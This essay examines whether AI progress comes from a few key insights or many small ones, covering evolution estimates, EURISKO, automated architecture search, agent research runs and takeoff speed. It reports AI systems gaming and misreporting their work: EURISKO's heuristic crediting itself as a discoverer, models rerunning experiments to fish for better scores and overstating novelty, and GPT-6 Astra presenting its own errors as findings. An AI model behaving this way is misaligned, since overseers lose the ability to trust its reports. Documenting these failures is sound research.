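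The program worked the same way throughout, but its progress was uneven. Soon after it found a circuit for OR, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. A few circuits became parts of many others, while most had little further use. A search with no understanding can therefore make uneven progress, with a few discoveries making many later ones possible.

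However, some of the understanding came from Arthur and Polak, who wrote the list of goals. They knew that a full adder is useful for building larger adders, but nobody knows which intermediate abilities lead to AGI. Their program could also check a circuit exactly and with little compute, which is rarely possible for a new way of training an AI model.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection is the strongest evidence that simple search can produce intelligence, since it did so with no understanding. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. The first is that evolution's success shows the problem isn't extremely hard, so clever engineers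 should be able to solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could repeat evolution's search on fast computers.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation engineers would need to repeat evolution's search. They assumed that the important insights lie in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. The world has about 10^19 insects, and if each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to include all other animals. If simulating one neuron in real time takes 1,000 operations a second, simulating 10^25 neurons over a billion years of evolution within one year would take about 10^37 operations a second. They gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44 because it is so uncertain how detailed the simulation would need to be. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10^16 operations a second.

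Even the low end comes to about 3 × 10^38 operations over the year, at least three trillion times what Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models. Engineers could need far less computation, because evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence. Much of evolution involved things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers could also test a simulated animal's abilities without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which is too wide a range to show whether the plan would work. Simulating a realistic environment would take additional computation that evolution didn't need, because organisms lived in the physical world.

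Language models have since gained many humanlike abilities with far less computation than this, so developers evidently don't have to repeat evolution to get them. But these models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with much of what human intelligence has produced. Their success is therefore weak evidence about what a search could find when it starts from nothing.

We also can't infer from our own existence that evolution found intelligence easily. Suppose only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produces intelligent beings. Those beings would still find that evolution had produced them, because the planets where it failed have no one to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

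Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observer selection effect. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favor a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers like us it predicts. A universe where most life-bearing planets produce intelligence could have about 10^1000 times as many such observers as one where almost none do, which outweighs almost any evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all observers who actually exist. Every observer comes from a planet where the search succeeded, whether success is common or rare, so we need other evidence to judge how common it is.

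Traits that evolved more than once are useful evidence, because our existence didn't depend on the repeats. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, and so did crows. So getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably doesn't take extraordinary luck. But nervous systems evolved only once, and the designs of octopus and crow brains might never scale up to human intelligence.

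The timing of intelligence on Earth is also evidence about how many unlikely steps it required. Suppose intelligence requires n steps, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then proportional to t^n. Intelligence appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the planet will probably stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among similar planets that succeed at all, the share that succeed as early as Earth did is (4.5/5.6)^n. That is about a fifth for seven steps, as Hanson calculated in 1998, but less than one in a billion for a hundred.

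Evolution may therefore have needed a few very lucky steps, but probably not hundreds. That would be consistent with AGI needing a small number of hard insights, though evolutionary steps correspond only loosely to insights. Some of the unlikely steps may have been in chemistry or cell biology, which AI developers can skip, and a step that was easy for evolution may still have required an enormous number of trials.

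### EURISKO

Around 1980, Douglas Lenat tried to build a search that would get better at searching. His first discovery program, AM, explored elementary mathematics by changing short pieces of code written in Lisp. It used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which changes to try and to judge which results looked interesting. AM started from ideas about sets and reached numbers and then prime numbers before its progress petered out.

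*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of AM's successor, explains that AM benefited from a lucky match between Lisp and mathematics. Many mathematical concepts can be defined in a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one definition often produced another that made sense. As AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page and most changes produced nonsense, so the search had good partial credit only while the definitions were short.

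AM also needed new heuristics for the new subjects it reached. Lenat and Brown reported in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that when the program changed its own heuristics the way it had changed mathematical definitions, the results were almost always useless or worse, though letting it study heuristics as one more subject had seemed straightforward. Some heuristics contained more than a page of code. For EURISKO, Lenat divided each heuristic into many small labeled parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to three, and the changes began to produce useful rules again.

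EURISKO's most famous success was in a 1981 tournament of the game Traveller, in which players designed fleets of warships. A ship had about 50 characteristics with roughly ten possible values each, so there were about 10^50 possible designs for a single ship. EURISKO started with a sensible fleet of 20 large ships, changed it at random and simulated battles between the versions. It soon found patterns, such as an advantage for smaller ships with more armor, and turned them into rules that guided later changes. After 1,300 hours of computing it had a fleet of 96 mostly slow, heavily armored ships, which won the tournament. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

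Lenat guided EURISKO's search. About every 12 hours of computing time, he looked through the results, removed bad rules and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and the program 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone. He acknowledged that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

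A search favors whatever scores well on its test, which can include rules that tamper with the score. One of EURISKO's new heuristics quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to put part of the code where the program couldn't change it.

Learned heuristics could make search much more efficient. In a simulation of evolving animals, random mutation made almost no progress. Lenat's program EURISKO then learned which changes tended to go together, so a single generation could produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears, changes that were useful mainly in combination. In circuit design, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Lenat thought that a rate of one in a billion would have been hopeless, and that one in five would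 have made the program unnecessary.

EURISKO did worse elsewhere. It found no powerful new heuristics in set theory or number theory, perhaps because people had already explored those fields thoroughly. Its changes to large programs usually broke them, since thousands of parts had to keep working together.

Haase (1987), who partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO while developing his own program, offers one explanation for why such programs stall. In *Discovery Systems*, he argued that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts to make further ones. AM couldn't do this with the rule that took it from lists to numbers. The rule recognized only a few kinds of similarity between lists and couldn't be applied to the numbers it had produced, so AM used it only once. Arthur and Polak's program avoided this problem because every circuit it saved could become part of another.

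In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compared EURISKO's self-improvement to buying bonds that pay too little interest to buy many more. If each useful heuristic leads on average to half of another one, a stock of 100 grows to 200 and then stops. The stock keeps growing only if each heuristic leads on average to at least one more. Fermi's reactor had the same threshold, and EURISKO apparently stayed below it.

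For decades, outsiders had to rely largely on Lenat's descriptions of the program. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that enthusiasts found its code in an archive of Stanford University files after he died in 2023. One of them has since run it almost unchanged, so others can now check what the program does.

### How insight shrinks the search

Yudkowsky made the general case against relying on search in a post of 7 December 2008, "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". He criticized plans for building AI without understanding intelligence, such as running neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain, or entering huge numbers of common-sense facts. He accepted that copying a brain neuron by neuron would eventually work, and that evolving an AI would too, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. But he thought people chose such plans because they mistook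 their own ignorance for a fact about the problem. He compared them to alchemists, who probably thought their work was just very difficult and didn't realize that they lacked chemistry. He wrote that "things got much easier to do" once scientists had that insight.

In the ten-component example, suppose each component has 20 options and the design works only when all ten are right. A blind search may then take about 10^13 tests. If a theory rules out all but two options for each component, only 2^10 = 1,024 combinations remain. That makes the search ten billion times shorter, even though the theory doesn't identify the right design. One insight of this kind could shorten the search more than decades of improvement in computers.

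Hanson replied that "some systems can just be a mass of details", and that mastering such a system means mastering the details. A theory helps little if the right option for each component depends on facts the theory doesn't cover. The two answers are compatible, because a few principles can narrow the search and still leave thousands of details to find by testing.

Neural networks, which Yudkowsky dismissed in that post, have done much better than he expected, even though their developers still only partly understand what happens inside them. Their success doesn't refute his second objection, that people who don't understand how an AI works can't predict that it will behave well.

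The success of neural networks doesn't show that blind search is enough, either, because gradient descent, the method that trains them, calculates whether raising or lowering each of a network's adjustable numbers would reduce its error. The training program then changes all of them slightly in the better direction. This provides partial credit for billions of components at once. The calculation takes only a few times as much computation as running the network, while testing a billion numbers one at a time would take a billion runs to get the same information. Developers didn't need to understand the finished network, but someone had to discover this efficient way to search for it.

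However, gradient descent can't easily make every choice. It adjusts the numbers inside a network after developers have chosen the network's design, data and training procedure. To find out whether a different design or procedure would be better, they usually still have to train another model with it and compare the results.

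## What has automated search for AI designs found?

Since about 2016, researchers have been trying to automate the design choices that gradient descent doesn't make. In an architecture search, a program proposes a network design, trains it, scores it and uses the score to choose the next one. People still decide what the program can change and how designs are scored. Later systems have searched in much the same way for optimizers, learning rules and faster code.

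### The first wave

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google had one neural network write descriptions of other networks, layer by layer. Reinforcement learning made the first network more likely to repeat choices that led to high-scoring designs. The program trained 12,800 networks to recognize small images, using 800 graphics chips for about four weeks, and the best one roughly matched the best networks people had designed.

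Three years later Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar checked how much the learned part of such programs contributed. They picked designs at random from the same list of options and did about as well as the leading search methods. Those methods apparently succeeded mostly because the people who wrote the list had left out designs that were unlikely to work.

Between 2019 and 2023, Google researchers also ran four searches that gave their programs different kinds of freedom:

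| Search | What the program could change | What it found | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer (2019) | The layers and connections of a translation model, starting from the transformer | A design that translated equally well with over a third fewer parameters | Developers mostly kept the original transformer |
| AutoML-Zero (2020) | Short programs made of basic mathematical operations | Two-layer neural networks that learn by gradient descent, then a few later refinements | People already used these methods |
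| Primer (2021) | The basic operations inside a transformer | Mainly two changes, one of which squares the output of an activation function | The NanoGPT speedrun and some of Nvidia's language models use the squared function |
| Lion (2023) | The update rule of an optimizer, starting from a variant of Adam | A simpler rule that needs less memory | Google used it for search advertising, but most developers stayed with Adam's variants |

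AutoML-Zero came closest to searching without human insight, and it rediscovered ideas that people already had by the 1980s. The other three searches started from a working human design and improved it modestly. Primer's squared function is the kind of small, separable improvement that Hanson expects to make up most progress. In the Lion search, researchers also had to remove redundant lines from the winning program.

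### A learning rule that a program discovered

In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent learns from experience. Most human-designed rules use a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used a program to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The program trained only on toy problems, where it found its own alternative to the value function. The resulting rule worked fairly well on much more complex Atari games.

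DeepMind published a much stronger version, DiscoRL, in 2025. Its released rule matches or beats human-designed ones on three sets of video games, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), which also tries the rule in cooperative games. People chose the games and the general form of the rule, which is a neural network. DiscoRL uses gradients to calculate how changes to the rule would affect the agents that learn from it, rather than relying on blind trial and error.

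According to *GREMLIN* (2026), the search for an early version of the rule used about 600 million steps of play for each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion in all. *GREMLIN* follows the same procedure on simpler problems with about 150 times fewer steps, partly for budget reasons.

DiscoRL is the best evidence so far that a search can replace a central part of a learning method, not just adjust its details. But it is hard to say what insight the search found, because it produced a neural network rather than a principle that people can state. Attempts at a game are also easy to score, so success there doesn't show that the same procedure would find a better way to train language models.

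### AlphaEvolve inside Google

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, searches for better computer programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer gives the system instructions, a working piece of code and a program that scores new versions. Language models propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores the results, then keeps the best correct versions as material for further changes. It also keeps some variety among them, so the search is less likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

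Google has used several of the results. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that a new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of code for training Gemini, Google's language model, 23 percent faster. According to DeepMind, this cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 percent.

These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are small as progress in AI. Halving training time would take about 69 separate 1 percent improvements, and matching the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated would take nearly 180. AlphaEvolve might produce that many if enough parts of the system have room for improvement, but then progress would come from many small ideas.

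### ASI-Arch and its 105 designs

ASI-Arch is a set of language-model agents that design networks, write the code and analyze the results. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to linear attention. In ordinary attention, a network compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention uses a memory of fixed size. Long texts then take much less computation to process, but the network can store only some of the information in them.

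The researchers chose this field, the tests and a human design called DeltaNet as the starting point. They also gave the agents about 150 notes summarizing ideas from roughly 100 papers. ASI-Arch then ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters. Each took an average of 5.6 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 designs with 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They also trained five with 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

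The best of the five scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on average across 14 accuracy tests. Mamba2, a well-known human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. These results don't support the comparison in the title of the project's first version, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. DeltaNet and a closely related human design differed by 6.6 points on a single reading test, enough to move the 14-test average by about half the winner's gain. The winner gained 1.52 points on the tests that guided the search but only 0.25 points on six new ones. Another of the five beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points overall.

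The gains are even less impressive because the new designs are slower. All the large models trained on the same amount of text, but the five new designs processed it 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 42 percent more memory. Given the same computing time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text and closed some of the gap.

Xu and colleagues also report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and infer that more computing reliably brings more breakthroughs. But a search that learned nothing would produce the same line if a constant share of its designs beat a fixed standard. ASI-Arch's 50 best designs kept improving, which is better evidence that it learned. The researchers also extracted general rules from the 105 designs and applied them to three other kinds of network, which gained 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14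 points.

A language model classified where each design's ideas came from:

| Origin of the ideas | All designs | Best 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Human literature | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| ASI-Arch's earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| New | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The best designs used new ideas less often than the rest and relied mainly on familiar parts such as gates and convolutions. The search recombined parts and used experiments to decide which combinations to keep. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. Its search for network designs also starts from about 150 notes on 100 papers.

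### One agent working for ten weeks

Most of these projects report more about what a search found than about how it proceeded. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) documents every step of one search. The researchers gave a single agent a research problem, and it tested about 100 hypotheses over ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours.

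The problem was an unusual image-recognition network. A vision transformer normally divides an image into patches and uses attention to compare them. In this network, attention could only compare channels, the features the network measures across the whole image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this restriction partly because most published advice about vision transformers wouldn't apply.

For each hypothesis, the agent wrote down its reasons, made one change, trained the network and compared the result with the best so far. It kept the change if accuracy improved and otherwise restored the previous version.

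The first change the agent tested produced 79.5 percent of the total gain in accuracy, measured in percentage points. The initial network correctly classified 69.67 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. The agent then added feed-forward layers, which process the information that attention has gathered, and this first change raised accuracy to 91.08 percent. All later changes together raised it to 96.59 percent.

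That figure overstates how much of the progress came from the first change, because each further point of accuracy is harder to gain as accuracy approaches 100 percent. The first change cut the error rate from 30.33 to 8.92 percent, and later ones cut it to 3.41 percent, so on a log scale the first change accounts for 56 percent of the progress. The network also grew from 1.7 million to about 6 million parameters during this work, so some of the gain may have come from size. The idea was also hardly a discovery, since the agent added feed-forward layers, which the starting network lacked but nearly every transformer has.

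Accuracy had reached 94.11 percent after the agent tested 13 hypotheses. It then tested 29 more, mostly changes to numerical settings, and gained less than one percentage point. It kept six of these changes, but three improved accuracy by 0.04 points or less, which is at most four of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Chance differences between training runs could easily be larger, and the agent didn't repeat its runs to check.

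Progress resumed when the researchers gave the agent access to scientific papers. The share of hypotheses that changed the code, rather than just a setting, rose from 5 to 76 percent. Accuracy rose from 95.10 to 96.59 percent over the next 21 hypotheses. But the researchers had also explicitly allowed the agent to change code and told it to cite a paper or say that it was speculating. These new instructions may therefore have helped more than reading the papers did.

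Some lessons from CIFAR-10 did not carry over to harder problems. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the agent worked with a network of about 22 million parameters. Three settings that had helped on CIFAR-10 hurt performance there, including turning off the blending of training images. The agent didn't recheck these choices until the researchers told it to. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it tested 18 hypotheses and kept two, which raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 percent. That was usable but below the best networks of the time.

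### What the agent rediscovered and what it missed

The agent found several results that other researchers had already published. With a fixed number of parameters, making the network deeper worked better than making it wider. Drop-path, a method that randomly skips parts of a network during training, hurt a network that hadn't yet fitted its data well. The agent also found that attention between channels worked better as a single operation than split into several parallel "heads", although multiple heads usually help in ordinary attention.

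Safdar and Saadeldin count these as independent rediscoveries because the agent hadn't looked up the relevant papers first. They acknowledge that the agent might have been repeating patterns from its training data. The result about attention heads is the most convincing, since it went against common practice. The agent tried multiple heads in two versions of the network, and accuracy fell both times.

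It also didn't try, at first, several directions the researchers had listed in its instructions. It never tried distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one, or a curriculum that orders training examples by difficulty. It didn't repeat runs with different random starting values, which would have shown how many of its small gains were real. It tried some of the other listed ideas only after the researchers pressed it to be bolder.

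The keep-or-discard rule explains much of this caution. Only immediate improvements counted, so the agent could get stuck at a local optimum. But the rule doesn't explain all of the caution. After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed several safe ones in a row even when it was free to try another bold one. Late in the project, the agent recommended in its notes that it "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then it proposed another small modification of the current design.

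Safdar and Saadeldin suggest developing several competing designs at once and requiring the agent to try an unfamiliar idea every few attempts. They studied only one run of one agent, so they can't say how much these changes would help. The run also involved more human work than "autonomous" implies. They recorded nine interventions, including the initial instructions and the decision to stop, and spent one or two hours a day watching for problems during active periods.

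### A team that built on a worse result

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used a less greedy procedure. They used a team of 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile describing a different scientific background, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. Each copy kept private notes and could read all the others' results, including the failures.

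Only one agent at a time could propose an experiment. After each had taken one turn, the program gave the next turn to the agent with the highest value of

r + c√(log T / N),

where r is the agent's average recent contribution, N is how many recent turns it has had, T is the total for the team and c sets the weight on exploration. The first term favors agents whose ideas have worked. The second grows when an agent has had few turns, so nobody stays out for long.

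Over 80 rounds, the team trained and scored 63 designs with 150 million parameters each. People had set the task, the tests, the overall shape of the network and the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, beforehand. The baseline and the earlier designs that Liu and colleagues describe in their account of the field were all recent human designs, so ASI-Arch's designs evidently hadn't become the standard starting point.

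The winning design adds a second, simpler memory to the baseline. The new memory supplies the same context regardless of the question, while the original memory supplies details that depend on it. One agent introduced the extra memory, drawing on a recent human-written paper, and two others refined it. The next version predicted text better but was worse at reasoning and retrieving facts. Another agent studied that trade-off and produced the winner by reversing the order in which the two memories learn from their errors. A rule that considered only the overall score would probably have discarded the version that led to this change.

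At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design still beat the baseline in every category, and Liu and colleagues gave both models about the same total computation. This is better evidence than ASI-Arch's comparison with DeltaNet. But the advantage on synthetic retrieval tests shrank from 4.0 points in the smaller model to 0.4 in the larger one, so extrapolating from the small experiments would have overestimated it.

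The winning version of the team scored 1.04, on a scale where the baseline gets 0, and three other versions did worse. The version without scientific profiles reached its best score, 0.54, in round 22 and never improved on it. The version without private notes scored 0.56, and the version that gave all agents equal turns scored 0.76. These comparisons rest on single runs, so luck may explain part of the differences, but they suggest that how a search is organized can matter about as much as the number of tests.

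### Can agents match a human advance?

It is hard to judge a new design when nobody knows how good the best possible design is. Researchers can instead give agents a problem that people have already solved and compare the results. In mid-2025, the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark turned 19 records from the NanoGPT speedrun into tasks. An agent received the code for one record and had to match the training speed of the next. Agents struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints about how people had made them.

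Models have improved greatly since then, but a harder test in 2026 had a similar outcome. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which a model tries to invent a better way to continue training a language model after pre-training. The baseline was SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

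Fable 5 found no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and excluded gains from rerunning the same experiment, the figure fell to 15 percent. Sol had apparently reused older methods.

Both models also presented their work misleadingly. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports also made the methods seem newer and more useful than they were. People or other programs therefore need to check the results of an automated search, which adds work for every apparent discovery.

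Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, such as GPT-6 Astra, still didn't match its results. Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Even with the right idea, the models had trouble making it work, which supports Hanson's view that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it is useful.

However, InnovationEval sets a high bar because it compares models against SDPO, a success that Epoch chose after people had found it. Many other human research projects fail and are never used for comparison. Each model also made only one attempt, which can't show how often a thousand attempts would succeed. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

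*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements for tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. The models could suggest promising research directions but were worse at turning them into practical experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

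A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, tended to settle for their first attempt, and had trouble recognizing which findings mattered most. But the best average score was now 82 percent, so if the two rounds are comparable, the models had improved considerably within weeks.

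### Why mathematics is different

In the same month, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a sum calculated from a square grid of numbers in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. Determinants are easy to compute even for large grids, but the proofs show that no method can compute every permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size.

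These proofs are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. The proofs may still combine known techniques, but if so, specialists had missed the combination for almost half a century. So the contrast with InnovationEval probably has less to do with originality than with how a search can test ideas.

Both companies released versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. If one candidate in a million solves a problem and each takes a second to check, a single machine can check a million in under 12 days. Testing a million small networks at ASI-Arch's average of 5.6 GPU-hours each would take 280 times as much computing as that whole project used.

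The check in mathematics is also exact, so a wrong proof doesn't pass by luck. More attempts therefore don't add false discoveries the way they can when each test is a noisy training run.

A proved step also stays proved, so a search can store it and build on it, much as Arthur and Polak's program reused circuits. Some correct steps won't help with the final goal, however. A change that improves one network may not improve another. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had to reverse three of its settings when the network and the data changed.

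A proof can even establish an improvement too small to notice in practice. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, having simplified and strengthened a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The method lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a trillion numbers, that change alone reduces the work by only about 2 percent, and overhead could easily outweigh it. Timing the method would be a poor way to discover the improvement, but the proof applies to all possible lists.

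The value of a training method may also depend on scale, as the transformer's did. ASI-Arch's first round used networks with 20 million parameters, so it could have rejected a design that works well at larger scale. Liu and colleagues' larger test took roughly 60 times as much computation as one of their small tests, or about as much as their entire search.

More realistic tests can take far more computing. In OpenRSI, a project that measures how well agents can develop AI models, one agent's run on the pre-training task takes 18,432 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, nearly eight times what Safdar and Saadeldin used in ten weeks. The networks in this task have at most about 2.5 billion parameters, which is still small compared with leading language models.

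Some parts of AI development resemble mathematics. AlphaEvolve could check that new code gave correct answers and measure how fast it ran, without waiting for a new Gemini model to finish training. Search should keep finding improvements that can be checked this way. But a proof checker can't be used to judge whether a question was worth asking or whether a new concept will be useful elsewhere. If the insights that AGI needs are mostly new concepts, success at proving stated theorems is encouraging but indirect evidence that AI can find them.

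### Is a language model still doing simple search?

The outer loop in these projects is still a simple search, but a language model proposes the changes, which is very different from random mutation. The model has been trained on much of what people have written about machine learning, so it can pick out promising-looking ideas before they are tested and can often identify which parts have worked together before.

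This makes useful proposals far more common. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent succeeded with about one in five hypotheses even during its long plateau. Lenat thought a rate that high would have made EURISKO unnecessary. But those successes improved accuracy by an average of only 0.17 points, and some may have been noise. The agent seems to have succeeded this often partly because it understood the problem and partly because it proposed safe changes.

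The results therefore don't show that a search without understanding could find what AI still lacks. AutoML-Zero is a better test of that, and it found only small networks and a few known refinements. Agents based on language models start with decades of human insight, including the transformer. Their success shows how much more people can get out of existing ideas by combining and testing them automatically.

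Combining old ideas could achieve a great deal, since the speedrun's largest step, n-gram hints, was also such a combination. If most of the missing insights are similar combinations, agents may find them without any deeper understanding of intelligence, as long as the benefits appear in tests that developers can afford. If some are far from anything published, knowing the literature might even hold the search back. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept returning to a small set of familiar papers, and Liu and colleagues' team of agents stopped improving early when its members had no distinct backgrounds.

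## How does lumpiness bear on the speed of takeoff?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff can be both fast and smooth, though people often say "fast" when they mean "abrupt." *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates the difference with 10,000 years of economic history. On that scale the industrial revolution looks like a sudden explosion, yet world output roughly follows a single curve that keeps getting steeper.

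Lumpiness most directly affects how smooth takeoff is. If current AI lacks one insight essential to AGI, it may improve little until someone finds that insight, and then jump. If it lacks a hundred insights that each help a little, it improves in small steps. How long those steps take depends on the speed of research.

If AGI requires a hundred insights and researchers find one each month, they finish in eight years and four months. If AI makes research 50 times faster, they finish in two months, which would leave governments and companies almost no time to react even though no single step is large. If AGI instead depends on one essential insight, finding it might take decades, so an abrupt takeoff could come much later than a smooth one.

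This toy model makes research 50 times faster before the first insight arrives. More plausibly, each insight would speed up the search for the next. If each one makes research 4 percent faster, research still ends up about 50 times faster (1.04^100 is 50.5), but finding all hundred insights takes a little over two years. The first ten take more than eight months, and the last ten take about a week.

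The model also speeds up every part of research equally, although a training run takes time however quickly an AI thinks. If a quarter of the work on each insight consists of waiting for experiments, and only the rest becomes 50 times faster, most of the benefit disappears:

| Assumption | Time to find 100 insights |
|---|---|
| One insight a month | 100 months |
| All research 50 times faster from the start | 2 months |
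| Each insight makes research 4 percent faster | 25 months |
| 50 times faster, except for waiting on experiments | 26 months |

Two other simplifications matter. Researchers tend to find the easiest insights first, which would slow the later steps, and separate teams can look for several insights at once, which would shorten the whole process.

### The missing-piece argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that if programmers take a long time to find one key insight, AI might jump from below human level to far above it as soon as they do.

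The argument for a fast takeoff assumes that a general intelligence works badly until it has its last essential part, and that developers keep improving everything else while they look for that part. Once they find it, all the hardware, data and skill they have built up become useful at once. If they had not improved everything else, the last part would produce only a weak general intelligence.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the first premise was the comparison with chimpanzees, which share about 95 percent of our DNA. In 2008 he wrote that it "lightly suggests" that general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made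 little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, gave the best-known reply in a 2018 essay. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If the worse version is almost as useful and many people are trying, somebody will build it first. AI that can do most of a scientist's work, or do it slowly, should therefore appear before AI that does all of it well.

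Christiano thought the chimpanzee comparison was misleading because evolution wasn't selecting for technology or science. A few simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both, but would have given them little reproductive advantage. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years before opening a sales department, at which point sales shoot up. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to overlook such a profitable improvement.

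Yudkowsky answered that evolution hadn't selected human brains for generality either. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to design nuclear plants. He accepted that deliberate effort could change the path to generality, but he didn't think this made a smooth path likely.

Christiano's point considerably weakens the comparison with evolution but doesn't fully undermine it. If Tsvi is right that feedback from short tasks fails to reveal some important ideas, developers could overlook those ideas, much as evolution didn't select for the ability to do science.

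### Wright brothers and atomic bombs

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in an online chat. Christiano offered a test based on world output, which doubles about every 25 years. He predicted that output would double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent today. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

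Yudkowsky thought that important inventions often depend on what he called a secret sauce. The Wright brothers succeeded by building the first plane that could fly under control, not by building one with four times the wingspan of the last failure. Likewise, the Hiroshima bomb wasn't a larger version of an earlier bomb.

Christiano replied that the Wrights' plane had to get much better before it mattered economically. He argued that few people were working on flight partly because the first planes would be worth so little. As an invention becomes more valuable, he said, more people work on it, and they are more likely to find the intermediate versions. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said Christiano's argument also assumed that many investors would spend heavily before AGI arrived and that their money would buy large benefits along the way. Yudkowsky also thought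 that a core research group often stops benefiting from extra people at around 50 members.

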